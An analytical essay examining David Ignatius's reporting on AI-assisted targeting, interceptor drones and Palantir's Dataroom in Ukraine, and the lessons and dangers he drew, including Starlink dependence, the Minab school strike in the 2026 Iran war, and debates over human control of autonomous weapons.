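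Four days later, in *Ukraine's dirty war is just getting started*, Ignatius (2025) predicted "a bloody continuation of this terrible conflict" rather than the breakthrough some of Ukraine's supporters hoped for. He expected the front to remain a stalemate of drones and artillery, while the SBU and its rival, the military intelligence agency GUR, carried out more sabotage and targeted killings abroad. The GUR had just attacked a marine brigade's base near Vladivostok with truck bombs, using drones mostly as a diversion. The SBU had considered hiding sea drones in cargo containers to attack ships in the North Pacific, but apparently had not done so.

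The column mentions neither Palantir nor AI. The plan's success depended on secrecy, and Ignatius's sources told him that the SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, had kept it even from a key deputy. Most of the inside detail comes from unnamed intelligence sources, so outsiders can check little of it. The column's main forecast was right, since the war was still going on more than a year later.

### The Dataroom

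When Ignatius returned to Kyiv in January 2026, many homes had no heating because Russia had bombed the power system. Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed attack drones, were a big part of the problem. When Boot first visited Kyiv in May 2023, an attack with 25 missiles and nine drones counted as one of the largest of the war (Boot, 2026, *How Ukrainian drones paralyze the Russian invasion*). On 23 and 24 March 2026, Russia launched 30 missiles and nearly 1,000 Shaheds in 24 hours.

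Ignatius was at the defence ministry when Fedorov, the new minister, signed an agreement with Palantir to build the Dataroom, a project to train air-defence AI on Ukraine's war data. The resulting column, Ignatius (2026), was reprinted as *Ukraine, Palantir Partner On "Unconquerable" War-Changing AI Air Defense*. NV's *Ukraine plans AI air defense to stop Russia's terror* dates the column to 20 January.

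The training data consists of images and sensor readings from four years of real attacks. Defence Matters reports that the Dataroom already held selected visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shaheds. Ukrainian companies can use these to train recognition models in a secure environment built on Palantir's software, then test the models on other wartime data. A company can then load its model onto an interceptor, a cheap drone built to destroy other drones in flight. Once the interceptor is close enough, the model can pick out the Shahed in the camera image and steer the final approach. This would require less skill from the operator and might let one person manage several interceptors.

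Ignatius described a more ambitious project, in which AI would predict Russian attacks and guide cheap interceptors across the whole country, faster than people could respond. He wrote that if the project worked as planned, within six months Ukraine would have the "framework" for a national system of autonomous air-defence missiles that could finally make its cities safe. Defence Matters objected that a place to train algorithms is not a missile shield, that the interceptors were probably drones with machine vision, and that six months was not an official milestone. The criticism is fair because, although his forecast was conditional, Ignatius gave readers little sense of how much remained to be built between a trained model and a national defence.

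The column's other figures show how much Ukraine's arms industry had changed. In 2022, nearly all of Ukraine's strikes came from artillery, but by January 2026 nearly 90% came from drones. Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the state-backed technology incubator Brave1, counted 500 companies making small drones. Brave1 also told Ignatius that Ukraine's arms production capacity had grown from $1 billion in 2022 to an estimated $35 billion in 2025. Brave1 exists to promote this industry. Capacity also means what factories could produce, which may be much more than Ukraine can afford to order.

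Other Ukrainian sources give similar figures for the drones' share, although they count different things. In April 2026 a representative of the Azov Brigade's drone unit said that drones accounted for 92% of the brigade's kills and artillery for 3%. In June Kateryna Mykhalko, who speaks for Ukrainian arms manufacturers, cited military data showing that drones destroyed more than 80% of targets.

### The cost of shooting down a Shahed

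Hrytseniuk described the plan as "trading pawns for rooks". A Shahed costs about $20,000, according to an essay published by CIRSD, a foreign-policy institute, while the Western missiles Ukraine used against it early on cost $140,000 to $500,000 each. Ignatius reported that the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor with a radius of nearly 200 kilometres, costs a few thousand dollars.

Because some interceptors miss, the comparison has to use the cost per Shahed destroyed, which is the price of an interceptor multiplied by the number used for each kill. The table assumes an interceptor price of $3,000. Its two drone hit rates come from CSIS figures for attacks on ground targets, though rates against Shaheds may be quite different. The missile's hit rate is invented.

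| Weapon | Price each | Chance of a kill per shot | Shots per kill | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone, poor guidance | $3,000 | 15% | 6.7 | $20,000 |
| Interceptor drone, good guidance | $3,000 | 75% | 1.3 | $4,000 |
| Cheaper missile | $140,000 | 90% | 1.1 | $156,000 |

On these numbers, destroying a Shahed with poorly guided interceptors costs as much as the Shahed itself, and good guidance cuts that cost to a fifth. In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, a Ukrainian captain, Max Maslii, puts the number of Shaheds at more than 5,000 a month. Destroying 5,000 would cost $20 million with well-guided interceptors and almost $780 million with the missiles.

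The sum leaves out radars, crews and the value of whatever the Shahed would have hit. A $140,000 missile is worth its price if it saves a power station, but Ukraine cannot buy thousands of them every month. The table's figures also hold only if the crew can keep firing until something hits. An operator may get only one chance before the Shahed has flown past. If so, most Shaheds will get through when guidance is poor, whatever the interceptors cost.

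### Six months later

Ignatius's six months ended on 20 July 2026. By then, Ukraine was intercepting more than 90% of Russian drones and cruise missiles on an average night with the help of its own interceptor drones, according to an Economist article of 15 June summarised in Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, June 8–15, 2026*.

It is hard to say how much of an improvement this was. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98% in February 2025 to as low as 80% that October. In late April 2026, Oleksandr Yarmak, who created an air-defence brigade, said Ukraine was neutralising 70% of Russia's drone attacks and hoped to exceed 90% by the end of the year. A jump of 20 points in under two months seems unlikely, so these sources are probably counting different things. It is also unclear how many of the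 successful interceptors, if any, carried models trained in the Dataroom.

Ballistic missiles were a much bigger problem, and the interceptor drones were never meant to stop them. The Economist found that about two-thirds were getting through because Ukraine was short of Patriot-class missiles. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) projects that Russia will fire 840 ballistic missiles during the year and that Ukraine will stop only 10.2% of them. On the weekend after the six months ended, Russia launched one of the largest ballistic-missile barrages of the war, causing heavy damage across Kyiv. *The fastest way to help Ukraine stop Russia's missile threat* (2026), an article in Ignatius's newspaper, The Washington Post, called Ukraine's air defences a "porous shield".

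Cheap interceptors had arrived in large numbers, as Ignatius expected, but they had not made the cities safe. Whether Ukraine had the "framework" of a national system depends on what he meant by the word.

By that time the project had also lost its chief sponsor. On 15 July, Zelensky announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government. The pretext was slow reform of mobilisation, but Nieczypor (2026), in *Zelensky vs Fedorov*, reports that the president cited Fedorov's conflict with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi. Fedorov replied that Syrskyi and the General Staff had sabotaged the reform. Michigan Public's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026) described large protests in several cities. PBS's *Ukrainians protest Zelenskyy's ouster of his popular defense minister* reported that the air force's deputy commander, Col. Pavlo Yelizarov,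 resigned and warned that the dismissal would weaken air defence and lead to deaths.

PBS's *Ukraine fights under an interim defense chief after Zelenskyy's contested government shake-up* (2026) described the affair as a sign of a deep split between the military's old guard and its young innovators. Ignatius had praised Fedorov in January as the embodiment of Ukraine's inventive arms sector, and his column did not suggest such a split. On 19 August, parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara as defence minister by 312 votes to two, according to Gwara Media. Fedorov had declined several other posts. It is not clear what happened to the Dataroom after he left.

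### The front in 2026

Ukraine was doing better on the battlefield than it had for years. In April, Ignatius wrote in *What would Trump do if Putin struck Europe?* (2026) that the Russian army was at a standstill despite enormous casualties. Later that month, he reported from the Kyiv Security Forum in a column reprinted as *Ukraine Took Russia's Best Punch. Now It's Hitting Back. Harder* (2026), calling Ukraine a place where "the good guys are winning — or at least holding their own". Soldiers and manufacturers told the forum that they updated their drones and jammers every month, and Ignatius wrote that the event at times resembled a sales conference for Ukrainian drone-makers.

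Much of the improvement came from attacks on Russian supplies. Ukraine had begun using new mid-range drones to hit roads and railways 20 to 150 miles behind the front. One of them, the Hornet, costs about $6,000, according to Russia Matters' summary of a Telegraph article by Mike Martin. The summary calls the Hornet "AI-enabled" but doesn't explain what the AI does. The New York Times attributes the drones' success to better engines, better batteries and Starlink connections as well as AI.

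The Times put the number of mid- and long-range strikes at more than 5,000 a month. Independent investigators had located at least 130 mid-range hits in May, but they could count only those they had pictures of. The fuel shortages in occupied Crimea are better evidence that the campaign was working.

Ukraine's territorial gains were small. Syrskyi said that in May Ukraine retook nearly 40 square miles more than it lost. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, recorded a net Russian loss of one square mile between 12 May and 9 June, after Russian gains of 1,369 square miles over the previous year. Jack Watling of RUSI nonetheless saw a turning point that might push Moscow towards a ceasefire. Dmytro Kuleba, a former Ukrainian foreign minister, called such claims "largely nonsense", arguing that people recognise turning points only afterwards.

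Ignatius sided with the sceptics when Russia Matters asked him in an online chat on 15 June about a turning point. He answered that technology had allowed Ukraine to survive "where survival is a kind of victory". He called Russia a "learning army" that copied the best Ukrainian ideas, and expected at least another year of war. Hrytseniuk had similarly told him in January that the aim was to become "unconquerable" rather than to win.

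By late July, Russia's summer offensive had stalled on most of the front and Ukraine was retaking territory, as Stern, Hendrix and Korolchuk (2026) reported in *Why is Zelensky firing top leaders as Ukraine's outlook improves?* Ignatius remained worried. A column that La Nación carried on 4 September, *La ausencia de Estados Unidos está propiciando la guerra que más teme Europa* (2026), blames America's absence for bringing closer the war Europe fears most. In October the Atlantic Council noted further Ukrainian gains in the Donetsk region from a counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi. Russia, meanwhile, was deploying Rassvet, its own satellite communications network, to replace Starlink.

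## What lessons and dangers did he draw for future wars?

Ignatius believed the "overriding lesson" of the war in Ukraine, and of several decades of earlier wars, was that a motivated partner can win if the West gives it the right technology. He went to Kyiv in December 2022 to explore this idea. His second lesson was that the same technology would deter other aggressors, including China. He also raised dangers, mostly as questions, and added to them in 2024.

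### Motivated partners

Ignatius rested this lesson on his contrast between the Afghan army, which "cracked in a day", and the more determined Ukrainians and Syrian Kurds.

Afghanistan does not fit this argument well. Its army had lost tens of thousands of soldiers before it collapsed in August 2021. It had come to rely on American air strikes and on foreign contractors who kept its aircraft flying, and it lost most of that help when the United States withdrew. SIGAR, the American government's inspector for Afghan reconstruction, later judged the withdrawal the most important single cause of the collapse. Many Afghan soldiers did give up without a fight, but soldiers have good reason to give up when they know no aircraft will come to help them. Their motivation depended partly on the support, so Ignatius's two ingredients are hard to separate.

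The Kurds are better evidence, since they defeated the Islamic State with American help. But the Islamic State had no air force and no real arms industry, and victory did not protect the Kurds for long. In October 2019, months after the Islamic State lost its last village in Syria, Donald Trump ordered American troops away from the Turkish border, and Turkey attacked the Kurds.

Ukraine faces a far stronger enemy, and its supply of willing soldiers has shrunk. A nation's determination to resist does not guarantee that many of its people will volunteer to fight. *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre*, a 2025 study on the Australian Army Research Centre's site, reports that only about 12% of Ukraine's new recruits were volunteers and that the average age in its ground forces was around 43. Russia recruited almost 440,000 people in 2024. The study attributes Russia's slow gains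 up to that point mainly to its greater ability to replace its losses. In April 2026, Foreign Policy's *Ukraine’s Success Still Needs Troops More Than Robots* reported that recruiting and motivating soldiers was still getting harder.

Machines may make up for some of this. *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (Tucker, 2026) reported that Ukraine spent the spring and summer of 2026 retaking ground with air and ground drones while risking fewer soldiers. In June, Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026) reported that a small but growing number of European officials and analysts thought Ukraine might be on a path to victory. If they are right, Ignatius's lesson would hold in a changed form, with technology replacing some of the motivated soldiers it was supposed to help.

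His phrase "the West's unique technology" now looks less accurate. Lesya, one of the officers at the Kyiv demonstration, told him in 2022 that Ukraine would be selling software to Palantir by the end of the war. By April 2026, Ignatius was writing that Ukraine was surviving with help from "a stalwart Europe rather than a retreating United States", and that Europe desperately needed Ukraine's knowledge of drone warfare. Oleksandr Yakovenko, who founded the drone-maker TAF Industries, told the Kyiv Security Forum that European companies take two years to solve a problem that his industry can solve in a month. Many of the parts also come from outside the West. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns that Ukraine's drone industry depends deeply on Chinese sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements.

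### Would the technology deter China?

Ignatius called deterrence his "immediate takeaway". His message to Beijing was to "think twice", because he thought an attack on Taiwan would be much harder than China might imagine.

The best support for this comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine had almost no navy. In 2025, Ignatius credited the SBU's naval drones with forcing the Russian fleet to retreat. An army invading Taiwan would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of open water in ships, which are easier to find than tanks hidden on land. The American military's Hellscape concept calls for filling the Taiwan Strait with drones. *Translating Ukraine Lessons* considers this possible in the strait but much harder across the wider Pacific.

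Ukraine owns almost no satellites and uses its allies'. Russia has jammed their signals but has not shot them down. In a Pacific war, both sides would have large constellations, and according to the Australian study, each would attack the other's. Ignatius discussed this risk on the Washington AI Network podcast in May 2024. He described a Chinese satellite that had seemed dead in a "graveyard" orbit until it became active again and moved towards orbits from which it could intercept others. He also said that Russia regarded commercial satellites as legitimate targets. A targeting system like the one he saw in Kyiv would be much less useful if its satellites stopped working in the first week of a war.

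Taiwan would also be short of drones with enough range. Ukraine was making four million drones a year when the study appeared, but only about 30,000 of them, less than 1%, were long-range. Rain, heat and humidity make small drones less reliable, and Taiwan's typhoon season runs from May to November. Forest covers 60% of the island, compared with about 17% of Ukraine, so cameras would see less of any fighting on land. The forest could also help the defenders hide.

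Resupply may be the biggest difference between Ukraine and Taiwan. Western weapons reach Ukraine by road and rail from Poland and other neighbours. The Washington Examiner's *What Taiwan can and can't learn from Ukraine* argues that Taiwan would probably have to fight with whatever it had at the start, and that China has economic leverage over Taiwan's allies that Russia never had over Ukraine's. Asia has no equivalent of NATO to set up an operation like the one in Wiesbaden, and Taiwan has not joined large exercises with foreign partners for many years.

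Chinese military writers have drawn a less comforting lesson from the same war. The Australian study quotes research on a Chinese argument that the West's technological advantage over Russia faded as the war went on, so a country willing to accept heavy losses could win by prolonging the fight until industrial capacity mattered more than modern equipment. China has much more industry than Russia. Someone who accepts this argument might well reconsider a quick invasion and then prepare for a long one.

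It is hard to tell whether the technology has deterred China, which has not invaded Taiwan but had not done so before 2022 either. Russia should be easier to deter, since its army has years of direct experience with these weapons. Yet by 2026 Ignatius worried that Putin might attack elsewhere in Europe, perhaps in the Baltic states, a worry that *The Ukrainian Miracle* also recounts.

#### Karp's nuclear comparison

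Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Ignatius that advanced algorithmic warfare systems were now equivalent to "having tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". Tactical nuclear weapons are designed for use on the battlefield rather than against distant cities. Ignatius printed the comparison without questioning it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has some truth as an exaggerated way of saying that software can give one side a great advantage, but it fails as a claim about military power or deterrence. A nuclear warhead carries its own destructive force, while targeting software can only direct weapons that an army already has, which is why Ukraine still suffered from its shortage of shells in 2022. The comparison also assumes that only one side has the advantage, but by Ignatius's own account Russia was catching up within about 15 months. An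 enemy can also jam these systems, unlike a nuclear explosion. Deterrence also requires a believable threat. Everyone knows roughly what a nuclear weapon does, but much of the evidence on how well the software works is secret, so an adversary can easily convince itself that the software is overrated.

Even real nuclear weapons have done less for Russia than Karp's comparison suggests. Lissner and Warden write in *Foreign Affairs* that these weapons have not given Moscow the leverage many people expected. The weapons also did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian nuclear-capable bombers in Operation Spiderweb. By Ukraine's count, cited in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, that attack destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Lissner and Warden also ask whether China would keep its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if it were losing a war over Taiwan.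 Software that brought China close to defeat might therefore make nuclear war more likely.

The 2026 war on Iran was a fairly direct test of AI-assisted targeting, because the United States had it and Iran had nothing comparable. AI helped the United States find targets quickly, but that did not determine what destroying them would achieve. Trump had promised Iran's unconditional defeat, but three months later, according to PBS's *Washington Week with The Atlantic* (2026), he was on the verge of a negotiated settlement. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, concluded that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI.

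### Companies that can walk away

In December 2022, Ignatius asked how far countries should depend on entrepreneurs whose views could change. His example was Elon Musk, who had briefly threatened that autumn to stop providing Starlink. Ignatius wrote that Musk might decide that SpaceX was not being paid enough or that it was time for Ukraine to compromise, and could then "simply cut the line". In the 2024 interview, he suggested that Musk might also tire of the war because he wanted to make and sell Teslas in China.

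The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces in Crimea in 2022. *Translating Ukraine Lessons* repeats the common account that Musk turned Starlink off to stop it. Walter Isaacson, whose biography of Musk spread that version, corrected it in 2023, saying that Starlink was already inactive near Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Its sources said Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, the danger Ignatius described had already occurred by the time he visited Kyiv, during the campaign he used as his main example of success.

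Private control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users, which hurt Russia's long-range drone attacks. But Ukraine could not have ordered the company to do this.

The opposite problem arose the same month, when a company tried to restrict its own government. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as a supplier.

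The Pentagon argued, according to Fox News, that commanders must be able to use AI for any lawful defence purpose without asking a company's permission in the middle of an operation. This argument should carry weight with anyone who worries about Musk's power over Ukraine. But a supplier may sensibly refuse to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. Ignatius's warning was mainly about a chief executive being able to turn off a system during a battle, which is very different from a limit written into a contract beforehand.

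The government also could not change suppliers immediately. When the war on Iran began the day after Trump's order, Claude was still part of the American targeting system, according to a Washington Post account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Ignatius also asked what would happen when governments used these tools in "bad" wars. Nearly everyone he quoted in 2022 regarded Ukraine's war as a good one. The war on Iran was far more controversial, and it relied on the same family of technology. Central Command, which Ignatius had described in 2022 as a test bed, ran the American campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the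 weapons.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Iran's figure is at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), and other accounts go as high as 180.

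The Trump administration first blamed Iran without offering evidence, but by May American officials had told The New York Times that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. Reports on the cause point to an old record. Satellite images from 2013 show the school complex was once part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, according to Prospect. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, a summary of a Guardian article, reports that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military facility.

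If that is right, the error came at the start of the kill chain, and everything after it, including image recognition, could have worked perfectly. Even the battle damage assessment might have missed the error, because a check of whether the weapon hit the listed building would have recorded a success. Ignatius had written that these assessments strengthen the system, but they can do so only if somebody also checks whether the target was correctly identified in the database.

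Speed made such checks harder. By widely reported counts, American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If twenty teams had worked around the clock, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target, which might be enough to notice a playground in a recent image if that was part of their job. Nobody has published how many people did this work or what they had to check. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at RUSI, told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to produce targets quickly. The laws of war require attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military, and an army that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day is also choosing how much time it has to verify them.

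Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The denial is compatible with the reports about the database, but it leaves open whether the software should have warned users that a record was old. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders could not check the reported cause.

Opinio Juris objects to the narrow question of whether an AI mistook a school for a base, because it treats the software as a separate source of error when databases, analysts, commanders and deadlines all belong to the same targeting system. The reported facts support this view. In 2022, Ignatius feared that algorithms might take control and make decisions "for reasons they can't explain, at speeds that humans can't match". The targeting at Minab was that fast, but the reported reason for the error, that someone had not updated a file, is easy to explain.

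Ignatius discussed the Iran war on PBS on 29 May 2026. His warnings of 2022 and 2024 came before the strike, so they are not his verdict on it.

### Drones and human control

In his 2024 column on Ukraine's drones, Ignatius warned that as autonomous systems developed, the danger of escalation and of their spread around the globe was "huge". He cited Human Rights Watch, which warns of "digital dehumanization", and a coalition of activists that wants new law to limit autonomy in weapons. He also gave Ukraine's answer through Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser to its digital ministry, who told him that "the drones are fighting, not the people", and that the country's roughly 20,000 drone operators could work away from the front line, often in bunkers.

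Human decisions have caused most of the escalation since then. In Operation Spiderweb, for example, Ukrainian operatives used Russia's mobile phone network to launch the drones remotely. In the summer of 2026, Ukraine began a 40-day drone campaign intended to end the war. Knox (2026) writes in *How Ukraine's 40 day summer drone campaign to end the war backfired* that the campaign's attacks on shipping and warehouses provoked a devastating Russian response. Cheap long-range weapons made these attacks possible, whether or not any of the drones could steer themselves.

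Autonomy could add a different risk. A guest on Rodriguez's podcast described a future in which combat moves too fast for people to respond, and asked how anyone would control escalation or end such a war. Neither side in Ukraine has reached that point. Air defence comes closest, and there Ignatius welcomed the prospect of AI that would react faster than people could. His enthusiasm in 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict his fear in 2022, because an interceptor that destroys a Shahed normally kills nobody. The software would still have to reliably tell a Shahed from a crewed aircraft.

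In August 2026, writers in two politically different publications argued for limits on AI weapons. Gordon (2026) wrote in the left-leaning Intercept article *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* that people needed to act now that armies were testing AI-guided drones in real wars. Camosy (2026) argued in the conservative Washington Examiner article *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* that leaving human lives at the mercy of robots without human input violated the principles of our civilisation. Better accuracy would not answer Camosy's objection, because it is one of principle. Others worry that if a drone selects and attacks a civilian, it may be impossible to say whether the programmer, the commander or nobody is to blame.

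Ukraine's case is strong too. Its soldiers are scarce and many are middle-aged, and a machine that crosses a minefield in a soldier's place may save a life. Better guidance also means fewer misses. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV drones from 30–50% to around 80%, though that figure counts hits on the chosen target whether or not the target was lawful.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to. A drone flown by a pilot in a bunker also spares soldiers, and a person still decides whom it attacks. Ukraine is moving towards autonomy because of jamming. A rule could let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen but forbid it to choose targets itself. This would allow most current Ukrainian practice and meet much of the demand for human control. It would be harder to apply to a swarm with one operator, who might approve an area or a type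 of vehicle rather than each target.

Enforcement would be even harder. The same camera and small computer can follow a target that a pilot has marked or search for one without a pilot, and the software might be the only difference an inspector could find.
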